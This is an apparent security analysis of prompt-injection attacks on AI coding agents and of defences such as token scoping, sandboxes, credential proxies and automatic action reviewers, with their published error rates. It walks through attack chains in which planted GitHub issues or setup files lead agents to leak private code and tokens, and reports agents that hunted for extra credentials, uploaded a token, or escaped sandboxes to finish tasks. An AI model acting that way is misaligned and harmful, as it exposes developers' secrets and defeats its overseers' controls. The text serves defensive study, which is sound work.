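"Read-only" is therefore a misleading label for an agent that can also publish. In *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi calls the comment a built-in publishing mechanism. It provided the means of sending data out that the "lethal trifecta" requires.

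GitHub also filters what the agent reads. For public repositories, GitHub says its tools automatically withhold content below a trust level called "approved". MCP Directory lists content filtering among the defences in place during Noma's test but doesn't explain how the planted issue still reached the agent. The researchers may have posted it from an account that the repository trusted. If so, we can learn little from the test about whether the filter would block a stranger's issue.

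If an agent has to read private code, the team can have it write its output to a private repository. Safe outputs normally go to the repository where the workflow runs, but a setting can send them to another one. An agent triggered by a public issue could then report its findings privately, and a developer could decide what to tell the person who reported the bug. A wildcard in that setting lets the agent choose the repository during the run, so an injected agent could choose a public one.

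Noma recommends restricting what agents can disclose publicly, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). MCP Directory suggests that a person approve any public output from a workflow that outsiders can trigger. This restores the confirmation prompt where it would help most, but the agent can no longer answer on its own. MCP Directory also suggests an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. An alert may come too late to stop the comment, but it would shorten the time the comment stays public.

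### Three related disclosures

In the GitLost test, the agent never disclosed a credential, whereas researchers stole credentials in three other sets of tests that year.

The first was RoguePilot, which the cloud security company Orca Security disclosed in February. It affected GitHub Codespaces, which are cloud development environments. According to The Hacker News, when a developer opened a codespace from a planted issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's text as a prompt. Copilot could then send the codespace's GitHub token to the attacker's server, which could let the attacker take over the repository. The developer was present but had agreed only to open the codespace.

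In April, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions. Techzine reports that Anthropic's security-review agent posted its Anthropic key and the workflow token in a pull request comment. Google's Gemini agent posted its Gemini key on an issue. GitHub's Copilot agent exposed four credentials in code it pushed to the repository.

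Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference in August. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated job. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that the Claude Code attack could run the attacker's commands on the runner, expose tokens and change the repository. In a Codex workflow for finding duplicate issues, planted instructions carried over from one agent run to the next and influenced a second agent.

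*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged took secrets from the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, not only from repositories set up for testing. The objection that the researchers created the weakness themselves therefore doesn't apply to Novee's findings as it does to GitLost. Novee also found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, so the problem extends beyond the vendors, but we can't tell how common it is without knowing how many repositories Novee examined.

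| | GitLost | RoguePilot | Comment and Control | Novee's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Assigned issue | Developer opens a codespace from an issue | Pull request, issue or comment | Public issue |
| Credential involved | Added token for private repositories | Codespace's GitHub token | Model providers' keys and GitHub tokens | The automated job's tokens and other secrets |
| Route out | Public comment | Outside server | Public comment or pushed code | Varied; one Claude Code attack used requests to Hugging Face |
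| What was exposed | A private README | The token, and possibly control of the repository | The credentials themselves | Secrets, and in some cases control of the runner |
| Test or real attack | Test on Noma's own repositories | Researchers' demonstration | Researchers' demonstration | Demonstration that included the vendors' repositories |
| Vendor's response | No code fix at publication; reports differ on documentation | Microsoft patched it | Bounties from all three vendors | Fixes from the vendors |

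The vendors disagreed about how serious such findings were. Anthropic rated its part of Comment and Control 9.4 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. GitHub at first called its part a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500. Google paid $1,337. None of the three assigned a CVE or published an advisory, according to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. A team running one of these agents may therefore not have learned of the problem from its usual security alerts.

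The Gemini CLI flaw that Novee found did get a CVE and the maximum score of 10.0. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists Gemini CLI versions before 0.39.1 as affected. It reports no confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's findings at disclosure, which does not rule out isolated attacks.

### What narrower set-ups would have changed

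A team could limit an automated agent by giving it a token for a single repository, running it in a job that holds no secrets, or having a separate step check and publish its output. The table shows the likely effect of each measure on the four cases, inferred from how the attacks worked rather than from repeated tests.

| | Single-repository token | Job without secrets | Separate step that checks and publishes |
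|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost | Prevents the leak | Prevents the leak, because the added token was a secret | Already present; it would have to check the text as well as the type of action |
| RoguePilot | Limits a takeover to one repository | No token to steal | Little effect, because the token went straight to an outside server |
| Comment and Control | Doesn't protect the model providers' keys | No credentials to publish | Could catch credentials in comments if no other route is open |
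| Novee's findings | Limits changes to one repository | Much less to steal, but the attacker's commands still run | Little effect on commands or direct network requests |

A single-repository token works best against an attacker who wants data from another repository, and less well against one who wants the credential itself. The workflow token is already limited to one repository, but anyone who steals it while it is valid can do whatever it permits there, which is much less if it is read-only than if it can write. A model provider's key isn't tied to a repository, and a thief can keep using it at the owner's expense until someone cancels it.

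Removing secrets would have helped in all four cases, but an agent normally needs some way to reach and pay for its model. GitHub lists a model-provider credential as required for every agent that Agentic Workflows supports, although Copilot can use the built-in workflow token instead if a team turns on an option. According to DevOps.com's page on *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, teams then no longer need to create, store and replace a personal access token to run the workflows. This leaves one less long-lived secret to steal, but it doesn't limit what any token added for reading private code can access.

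If a job needs a secret, such as an API key, the team can keep it out of the process where the agent runs commands. A small program outside that process can add the key to each model request, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key. The agent could still waste money by sending requests through that program during the job, but it could not post the key in a comment.

How well a separate publishing step protects against prompt injection depends on what it checks and whether the agent can avoid it. GitHub's Copilot agent had secret scanning and a network firewall, but Guan still got credentials out. The step must also treat everything it receives from the first agent as untrusted. Novee's Codex attack reached a second agent through a file left by the first, so dividing a job between two agents doesn't protect the second if it trusts the first agent's work.

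### GitHub's 2026 plans for Actions

In March 2026, GitHub published a security roadmap for Actions that, according to Techzine, includes scoped secrets and an egress firewall. Scoped secrets would limit which jobs can use a given secret, so a workflow that answers public issues need not receive the key that another workflow uses to publish software. An egress firewall restricts which outside addresses a job can contact.

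Scoped secrets would reduce what an attacker could steal in attacks such as Comment and Control and Novee's, though the agent's own model key would still need protection. They would have helped against GitLost only if the team had withheld the broad token from the workflow that answered public issues. A firewall could block a direct transfer to an attacker's server, but it would do little to stop data from leaving through a comment or a code push, because a job that works on a GitHub repository has to reach GitHub.

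## Other credentials on the developer's machine, and sandboxes

An automated job starts with the secrets its workflow passes to it. A developer's laptop usually holds many more, left over from years of signing in to services. A coding agent's shell commands run under the developer's account, so unless restricted, they can open any file the developer can. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the code an agent generates "can access the files, credentials, and network available to its environment."

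| Credential | Where a command may find it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in environment variables | Inherited from the terminal that started the agent | The service that issued each key, such as GitHub or a model provider |
| Cloud keys | A file in the home folder | The company's cloud account, as far as the key's role allows |
| SSH keys | A hidden folder in the home folder | Remote servers, and code repositories that accept the key |
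| Login of GitHub's command-line tool, gh | A settings file or the system's keychain | Every repository the login covers |
| Browser sessions | The browser's profile folder | Websites where the developer is signed in |

A signed-in session can be as useful to an attacker as a password. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes attackers who got a backdoor onto a developer's work laptop and moved from there into the company's cloud environment. They probably used open sessions and credentials on the laptop, and they eventually withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency. These attackers used malware, but shell commands run by a prompt-injected agent could have had much the same access.

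### A narrow token next to a broad one

Suppose an organisation has 30 repositories, including the public "website" and the private "billing". A careful developer gives the GitHub MCP server a fine-grained token that covers only "website". Months earlier, the developer signed in to gh with access to all 30 repositories. The developer has also saved an always-allow rule for gh commands.

A planted issue now tells the agent to publish the contents of "billing":

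1. The agent asks the MCP server for a file in "billing". GitHub refuses, because the server's token doesn't cover that repository.
2. The agent runs gh in the shell to read the same file. GitHub accepts the request, because gh presents the organisation-wide token.
3. The agent opens a pull request in "website" that contains the text. Either token permits this.

The set of actions that the agent's credentials authorise is the union of what each credential authorises:

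*C* = *C*(server) ∪ *C*(shell)

With three operations (reading, opening a pull request and deleting a branch), the server's token authorises 3 pairs of operation and repository, and the gh login authorises 90. The 90 include those 3, so the agent can still use all 90 despite the server's narrow token.

Signing out of gh, or giving it the same narrow token, would cut the union to 3 pairs if no other credential opens the same repositories. An SSH key registered with the developer's GitHub account might still let the agent copy the code in "billing". A developer who wants a narrow token to limit the damage therefore has to check everything the shell can reach.

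### Agents that looked for other tokens themselves

An agent may search for other credentials on the machine, or send them elsewhere, even without an attacker. In an example adapted from its internal incident log, Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, the agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another entry, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

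According to Anthropic, neither incident involved prompt injection. The company attributes the upload to an overeager model that went beyond what its user intended, and it puts an agent's use of a credential it happens to find in the same category. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens. The incidents still matter for injection because an attacker may not need to know where a developer keeps a broader token if the agent tends to look for one.

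### Following a stranger's setup instructions

Running an unfamiliar project is a common reason to use a coding agent, and it exposes all these credentials at once. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN). A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded repository running. The agent followed the repository's setup steps, and an outsider gained a shell on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges.

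The outsider could then read every secret in the environment, including keys for Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and GitHub, and could install a way to return later. The harness no longer limited the damage, because confirmation prompts and deny rules apply only to the agent's tool calls and the outsider could type commands directly. Only the operating system and the services that accept the credentials could still block the outsider's actions.

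Hall and Engelbrecht don't say how many times they ran the attack or whether Claude Code's sandbox was on. 0DIN sells an AI security scanner, which the post advertises. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, 0DIN recommends that agents show what a setup command will actually run and that developers treat setup scripts from unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code.

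In some earlier versions of Claude Code, opening such a repository was enough. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, researchers reported three flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026 that let code run before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before processing the project's settings.

### The Nx compromise

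In August 2025, attackers stole developers' credentials on a large scale and tried to use the victims' own coding agents to find more. They did this by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software. Nx has about six million installs a week. The attackers had obtained its publishing token through a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub jobs. The repository had kept GitHub's older default, which gave those jobs write access. According to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for Nx, the malicious versions stayed available for four hours.

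The malware ran when someone installed one of these versions. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that it collected environment variables, the gh login token and credentials for npm, the service that distributes JavaScript packages. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with confirmation prompts disabled and instructions to list files that might hold secrets. Finally, it used gh to publish the collected data in public repositories on the victims' accounts.

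The attackers' program was already running on the machine, so this was not indirect prompt injection. The agents only helped the program search, and they added little. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that about half of the victims had at least one of the three tools, and that the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests made to it. Some attempts failed because bypass mode still needed the user's approval, and others searched only Nx's own folder. The search exposed 20,000 files in Wiz's sample, and the company saw fewer than 100 different working secrets in them.

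The conventional part of the malware did far more damage. Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public, including at least one GitHub token each. It also counted more than 2,000 different verified secrets. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories that exposed them. That share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

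The attackers used the delay to make more than 6,700 private repositories public with stolen GitHub tokens. They did this through at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. One organisation had over 700 repositories exposed. The newly public code contained thousands more working credentials. Datadog Security Labs reports that attackers used Nx tokens that nobody had replaced to spread Shai-Hulud, a self-replicating program that reached further npm projects in September 2025.

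Google Cloud describes the case of one victim, which Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. The malware stole a developer's GitHub token, which gave attackers access to the company's code. They extracted a service account's credentials from the company's automated jobs and used that account to gain a role in Amazon's cloud. The role had permission to create new roles, so they made themselves administrators. The whole sequence took less than 72 hours. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

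A token can therefore enable more damage than its own permissions suggest, because an attacker may use it to obtain other credentials. Google Cloud says that short-lived, fine-grained tokens restricted to chosen repositories would have limited the attackers' progress. This judgement concerns only one case, but it is plausible because each step depended on permissions broader than the work needed.

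Google Cloud and Strumpflohner both advise against keeping tokens in plain text. An encrypted store hides a token from a file search, but if gh can fetch its login from the store without asking the user, any command that runs gh can do the same.

### How file and network sandboxes work

A sandbox can keep a command from reading or sending a secret even when the harness has let the command run. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, it covers shell commands and every program they start. macOS enforces it with a built-in framework called Seatbelt, and Linux with a tool called bubblewrap. According to Anthropic, the sandbox treats files and network connections separately:

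- A command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds. Even there, it can't change Claude Code's settings or the files that run when a terminal opens.
- A command has no direct route to the network. It has to connect through a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the destination against lists of allowed and blocked domains.

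The list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user normally decides whether to allow it, but in auto mode the automatic reviewer decides.

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found a similar arrangement in Codex, which used Seatbelt on macOS and two security features built into Linux. OpenAI says that Codex, by default, can read files almost anywhere, write in the current workspace, and reach the internet only if the user allows it. Codex's cloud version offers either full internet access or access to a list of allowed domains, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

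| | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Files a command can read | Almost all, including credential files | Almost all |
| Files a command can write | Project folder, temporary folder and added folders | Workspace |
| Network | Through a proxy, with a decision for each new domain | Off unless the user enables it |

By default, both products restrict writing much more than reading. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so a developer has to name each one. If the developer doesn't name the file that holds their cloud keys, a sandboxed command can read it, and the network boundary has to stop the command from sending the keys elsewhere.

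The sandbox's network boundary doesn't cover Claude Code's own file and web tools, local MCP servers or hooks, which all run outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command prints a key, the key enters the model's context. An injected agent could then pass it to an MCP server, which might post it in a public issue without going through the sandbox's proxy. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine to put all these parts behind one boundary.

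The sandbox can also be absent without the developer noticing. On Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox unless it runs inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, though a setting can make the program exit instead.

### Why a sandbox needs both boundaries

Anthropic gives two reasons for using network and file boundaries together. An injected agent can read an SSH key and send it to an attacker if there is no network boundary. If there is no file boundary, the agent can gain network access by changing a startup file or program that later runs outside the sandbox.

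The model itself may offer little protection. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also asked it to send out the employee's Amazon cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, all using the same prompt. This was direct injection, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only a boundary around the agent could have protected the credentials, either by hiding the credentials file or by blocking the transfer.

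In the 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code's sandbox would probably have blocked the outsider's shell, because the setup command could not have connected directly to the internet. But if the developer had approved a retry outside the sandbox to get the project working, the outsider would still have gotten a shell. Anthropic also reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

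### What fewer prompts do and don't measure

Sandboxes let the harness run more commands without asking the developer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (20 October 2025) says sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers. Its employees may also have configured the sandbox better than most customers would. More importantly, the figure counts interruptions, and the post includes no comparison of attacks with and without the sandbox. Anthropic claims in the post that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated", but its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". The later wording fits the design better, since several of the agent's tools run outside the sandbox.

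### Keeping the secret behind a proxy

A command can't leak a token that never enters its sandbox. In Claude Code's web version, which runs on Anthropic's servers, the GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. Git, running inside, uses a different credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks that credential and the requested operation, for example by confirming that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

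Claude Code can block or mask credentials on a developer's machine. Blocking hides a file from sandboxed commands or removes an environment variable. Masking gives the command a placeholder, which the sandbox's proxy replaces with the real secret in requests to approved hosts. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them. If a developer uses a search pattern to mask part of a file and the pattern doesn't find the secret, commands can read the real file by default.

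Masking prevents theft of the token but not misuse. In the earlier example, gh would hold only a placeholder for the organisation-wide token, but the proxy would insert the real one when gh requested a file in "billing" from GitHub. The table shows what happens to that token in several set-ups. It assumes that gh runs inside the sandbox, that the token is stored only in gh's login file, and that the network rules allow connections to GitHub.

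| Set-up | Can a command copy the organisation-wide token? | Can a command use it to read "billing"? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with default file access | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox that blocks the login file | No | No |
| Proxy that inserts the real token | No | Yes |
| Proxy that also limits requests to "website" | No | No |
| Login replaced by a token for "website" | The broad token is gone | No |

These outcomes follow from how the controls work, and nobody has published a test of each one. The assumption about gh often fails on macOS, where gh may not be able to make secure connections from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation suggests fixing this by excluding gh from the sandbox, which gives gh full access and lets it use its stored login. If the file is blocked only for shell commands, Claude Code's own file-reading tool can still open it. A deny rule for reading the file blocks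 both, because Claude Code includes such rules when it sets up the sandbox.

### When an allowed destination carries the data out

If a sandbox has to allow GitHub, data can leave through GitHub, just as it can with a firewall around an automated job. The Nx malware published stolen secrets through GitHub, so a network rule that permitted GitHub might not have stopped it. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data out. By default, its proxy checks only the destination's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a bug fix from a copied private file.

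Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork's network rules had to allow Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could lead the agent to upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list of allowed addresses. Anthropic concluded that each entry on such a list is better understood as a "capability grant", since it permits everything the agent can do at that address.

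Anthropic's fix was a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's token, so the agent can no longer use an attacker's account. A company could do the same for GitHub by accepting only the credential it issued for the session. To stop a leak like the one in the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, where the agent used the owner's own account, the proxy would also need to limit which repositories the agent could read.

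Such a proxy is new software with its own flaws. Anthropic says the established isolation tools in its products held up, while its custom proxy failed in the Cowork case. OpenAI's policy for its own staff's Codex sessions is simpler. It allows expected destinations, blocks others outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

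## Automatic reviewers in place of human confirmation

An automatic reviewer decides whether to allow an agent's calls in place of a person, so a long task can run for hours with few prompts. Anthropic offers one in Claude Code, called auto mode, and OpenAI offers one in Codex, called Auto-review. Neither expands what the agent's credentials authorise, but a harmful call that would once have waited for a person's approval might now run without it.

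Auto mode became the default within months of its launch. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan, and Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. In August, it became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions from version 2.1.283 start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, and with every cloud provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the same change, based on a check on 12 November.

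This default applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Manual mode is still the default for unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's software kit, and organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Developers who had already chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

### How auto mode decides about a call

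Claude Code takes each tool call through a fixed order of checks:

1. It applies the developer's stored rules, apart from the broad allow rules that auto mode sets aside.
2. It runs read-only actions and edits inside the project folder without review. Changes to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need review, and the first read outside the project folder produces a prompt.
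3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP servers. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the call, the same model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the reviewer blocks the call, Claude Code tells the agent why, and the agent can look for a safer way to continue.

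Anthropic skips review of project edits because reviewing them would slow routine coding, and developers can inspect and undo them through version control. Calls that match a narrow allow rule also skip the reviewer, including calls covered by a stored approval for the GitHub server's file-reading tool.

The reviewer has to judge a call by what it would do, however the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer checks the script's contents. It also compares the call with what the user asked for. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise any action.

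Developers can set limits in conversation. If a developer writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the developer lifts the restriction. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and the restriction disappears if this removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer, a model that checks the agent's actions, receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page or a GitHub issue, before the reviewer sees the conversation. A stranger's GitHub issue can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the reviewer.

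The reviewer can catch many attacks without the missing text. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reads a file containing instructions to send the project's secrets to an outside address. Even without seeing the file, the reviewer has reason enough to block the resulting command, because it sends secrets to an address the user never mentioned.

Claude Code also removes the agent's messages from the reviewer's input, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer with a plausible explanation. On Anthropic's test of overreaching actions, the reviewer did worse when it saw both the messages and the tool results. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

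The reviewer loses useful information too. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. *Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that removing the agent's messages also hides its stated reason for choosing an action, so the reviewer has to reconstruct how the agent interpreted an ambiguous request.

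A separate injection check scans tool results, before the agent reads them, for attempts to redirect it. If the check finds one, it adds a warning but leaves the suspicious text in the result. To succeed, an attack therefore has to evade the check or override its warning, get the agent to follow its instructions, and produce a call that the reviewer approves.

### After repeated blocks

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer for approval. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the pending action.

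In March, Anthropic said Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the blocked call and the agent keeps working. A false alarm no longer ends the run, but an injected agent can also keep looking for a call that the reviewer will allow. Teams that use auto mode in automated jobs therefore can't rely on the limit to stop an attack.

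### Pushes to public and private repositories

The same git push can be routine or a leak, depending on who can read the destination. Anthropic therefore added a check on whether a push or pull request goes to a public, private or trusted repository. If the repository is known to be public, the reviewer should block secrets, personal data and confidential material that doesn't belong to that project. It should also block content from a private repository from going anywhere public. If the reviewer can't tell whether a repository is public, it doesn't block the push for that reason alone and relies on its other rules.

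Claude Code trusts the remote repositories configured when the session started. The reviewer blocks a push to one added later unless the user named it, and applies the same condition to pull requests in someone else's repository. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions auto mode blocked, but auto mode now allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working.

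In the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, the agent did almost exactly what these rules describe when it copied private details into a public pull request. The reviewer might still have missed this, because it would have seen the text of the pull request but not the private files. It would have had to infer from that text and the earlier calls that the details were private. Anthropic doesn't report testing this case.

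### Codex's Auto-review

In Codex, auto-review sends requests that would otherwise need a person's approval to a second Codex agent, which approves or denies each one and gives its reasons. These include requests to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, or use an MCP tool that requires confirmation. A developer can turn on auto-review without widening the sandbox.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
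|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and MCP calls | Calls that would need approval, mostly at the edge of the sandbox |
| Tool results | Removed | Included in a shortened record |
| The agent's messages to the user | Removed | Included |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | Prompts return; an unattended run continues | Codex ends the turn |

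OpenAI's reviewer can use tool results to check where a file name or an address came from, and can look up missing facts itself. But planted text in those results can reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that testers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands, but don't say whether this happened through tool results.

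When the reviewer blocks an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result another way. The developer can override the block, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse it again. OpenAI says Auto-review can make mistakes, "especially in adversarial or unusual contexts", and that it should complement a well-designed sandbox.

### The companies' first error rates

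In March 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of auto mode. The first used 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second used 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For the third, the company generated 1,000 attempts to leak data.

| Measurement | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
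| Overreaching actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 in 10,000, with the filter alone, to about 40. However, the full system also let through more of the dangerous actions than the filter alone would have. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

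A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is wide, from about 9% to 30%. This range applies only if the 52 cases are representative of overreaching actions in general. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The range for the synthetic leaks is narrower, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic wrote those cases itself.

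OpenAI's early figures look better but are harder to assess. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It blocked 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving stolen secrets, uploads or an attacker's code. When they added deletions and data tampering, the block rate for injection cases fell to 90.2%, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. They don't give the number of cases in either test.

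They also give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 internal actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found another way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With the reviewer, the user would have answered three requests instead of 720.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of how well a reviewer works. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block. Without knowing how many of Gusto's blocks were correct, we can't tell whether auto mode stopped any harmful calls there.

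### The Trajectory Labs injection test

For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic reported the success rates as percentages. The counts in the table are calculated from those percentages, assuming that the average for bypass mode covers the same three Claude models.

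| Models | Setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| The same Claude models | Bypass mode | About 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The Claude results show almost nothing about how well the reviewer works. In bypass mode, which ran without a reviewer, the attacks failed more than 99.9% of the time. Auto mode could have prevented at most about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the resistance came overwhelmingly from the models. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) had the same problem with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent proposed no harmful action in 288 runs, with or without the protection under study, so the runs did not measure the protection's effect.

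The OpenAI results show a larger effect, with 69% fewer successful attacks under Auto-review than under full access. But full access also removes Codex's sandbox, so the sandbox may have stopped some of the attacks that failed under Auto-review. To measure the reviewer's effect alone, the testers would have needed to keep the sandbox on in both settings.

Zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If every attempt were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because they use the same planted text and task. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would amount to only 72 observations, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The correct upper limit is somewhere between the two, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results by scenario that would help to narrow it.

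Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't among those in the results, so every tested model faced attacks designed for a different one. A real attacker could tune attacks against the model and reviewer that developers actually use, and auto mode would find those harder to handle. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs that August. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate.

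The comparison between the two companies also has weaknesses. Trajectory Labs gave both agents its own browser tools and didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic paid for the test and chose what to publish. The large difference in full access and bypass mode still suggests that the Claude models resisted these attacks better, but it doesn't show which company has the better reviewer.

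### Apollo's attacks and the flagged sessions

The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the reviewer had to judge harmful actions whether or not a current Claude model would have attempted them. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its data. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

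In the retest, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure may be too low, because Anthropic had used the shared attacks to make the improvements. If the unseen attacks also started from a 12% miss rate, the retest result implies that the reviewer still missed about 8% of them. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so we can't calculate a confidence interval. But the retest is better evidence for the reviewer than the injection test, because it shows an improvement on attacks that Anthropic couldn't prepare for.

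Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

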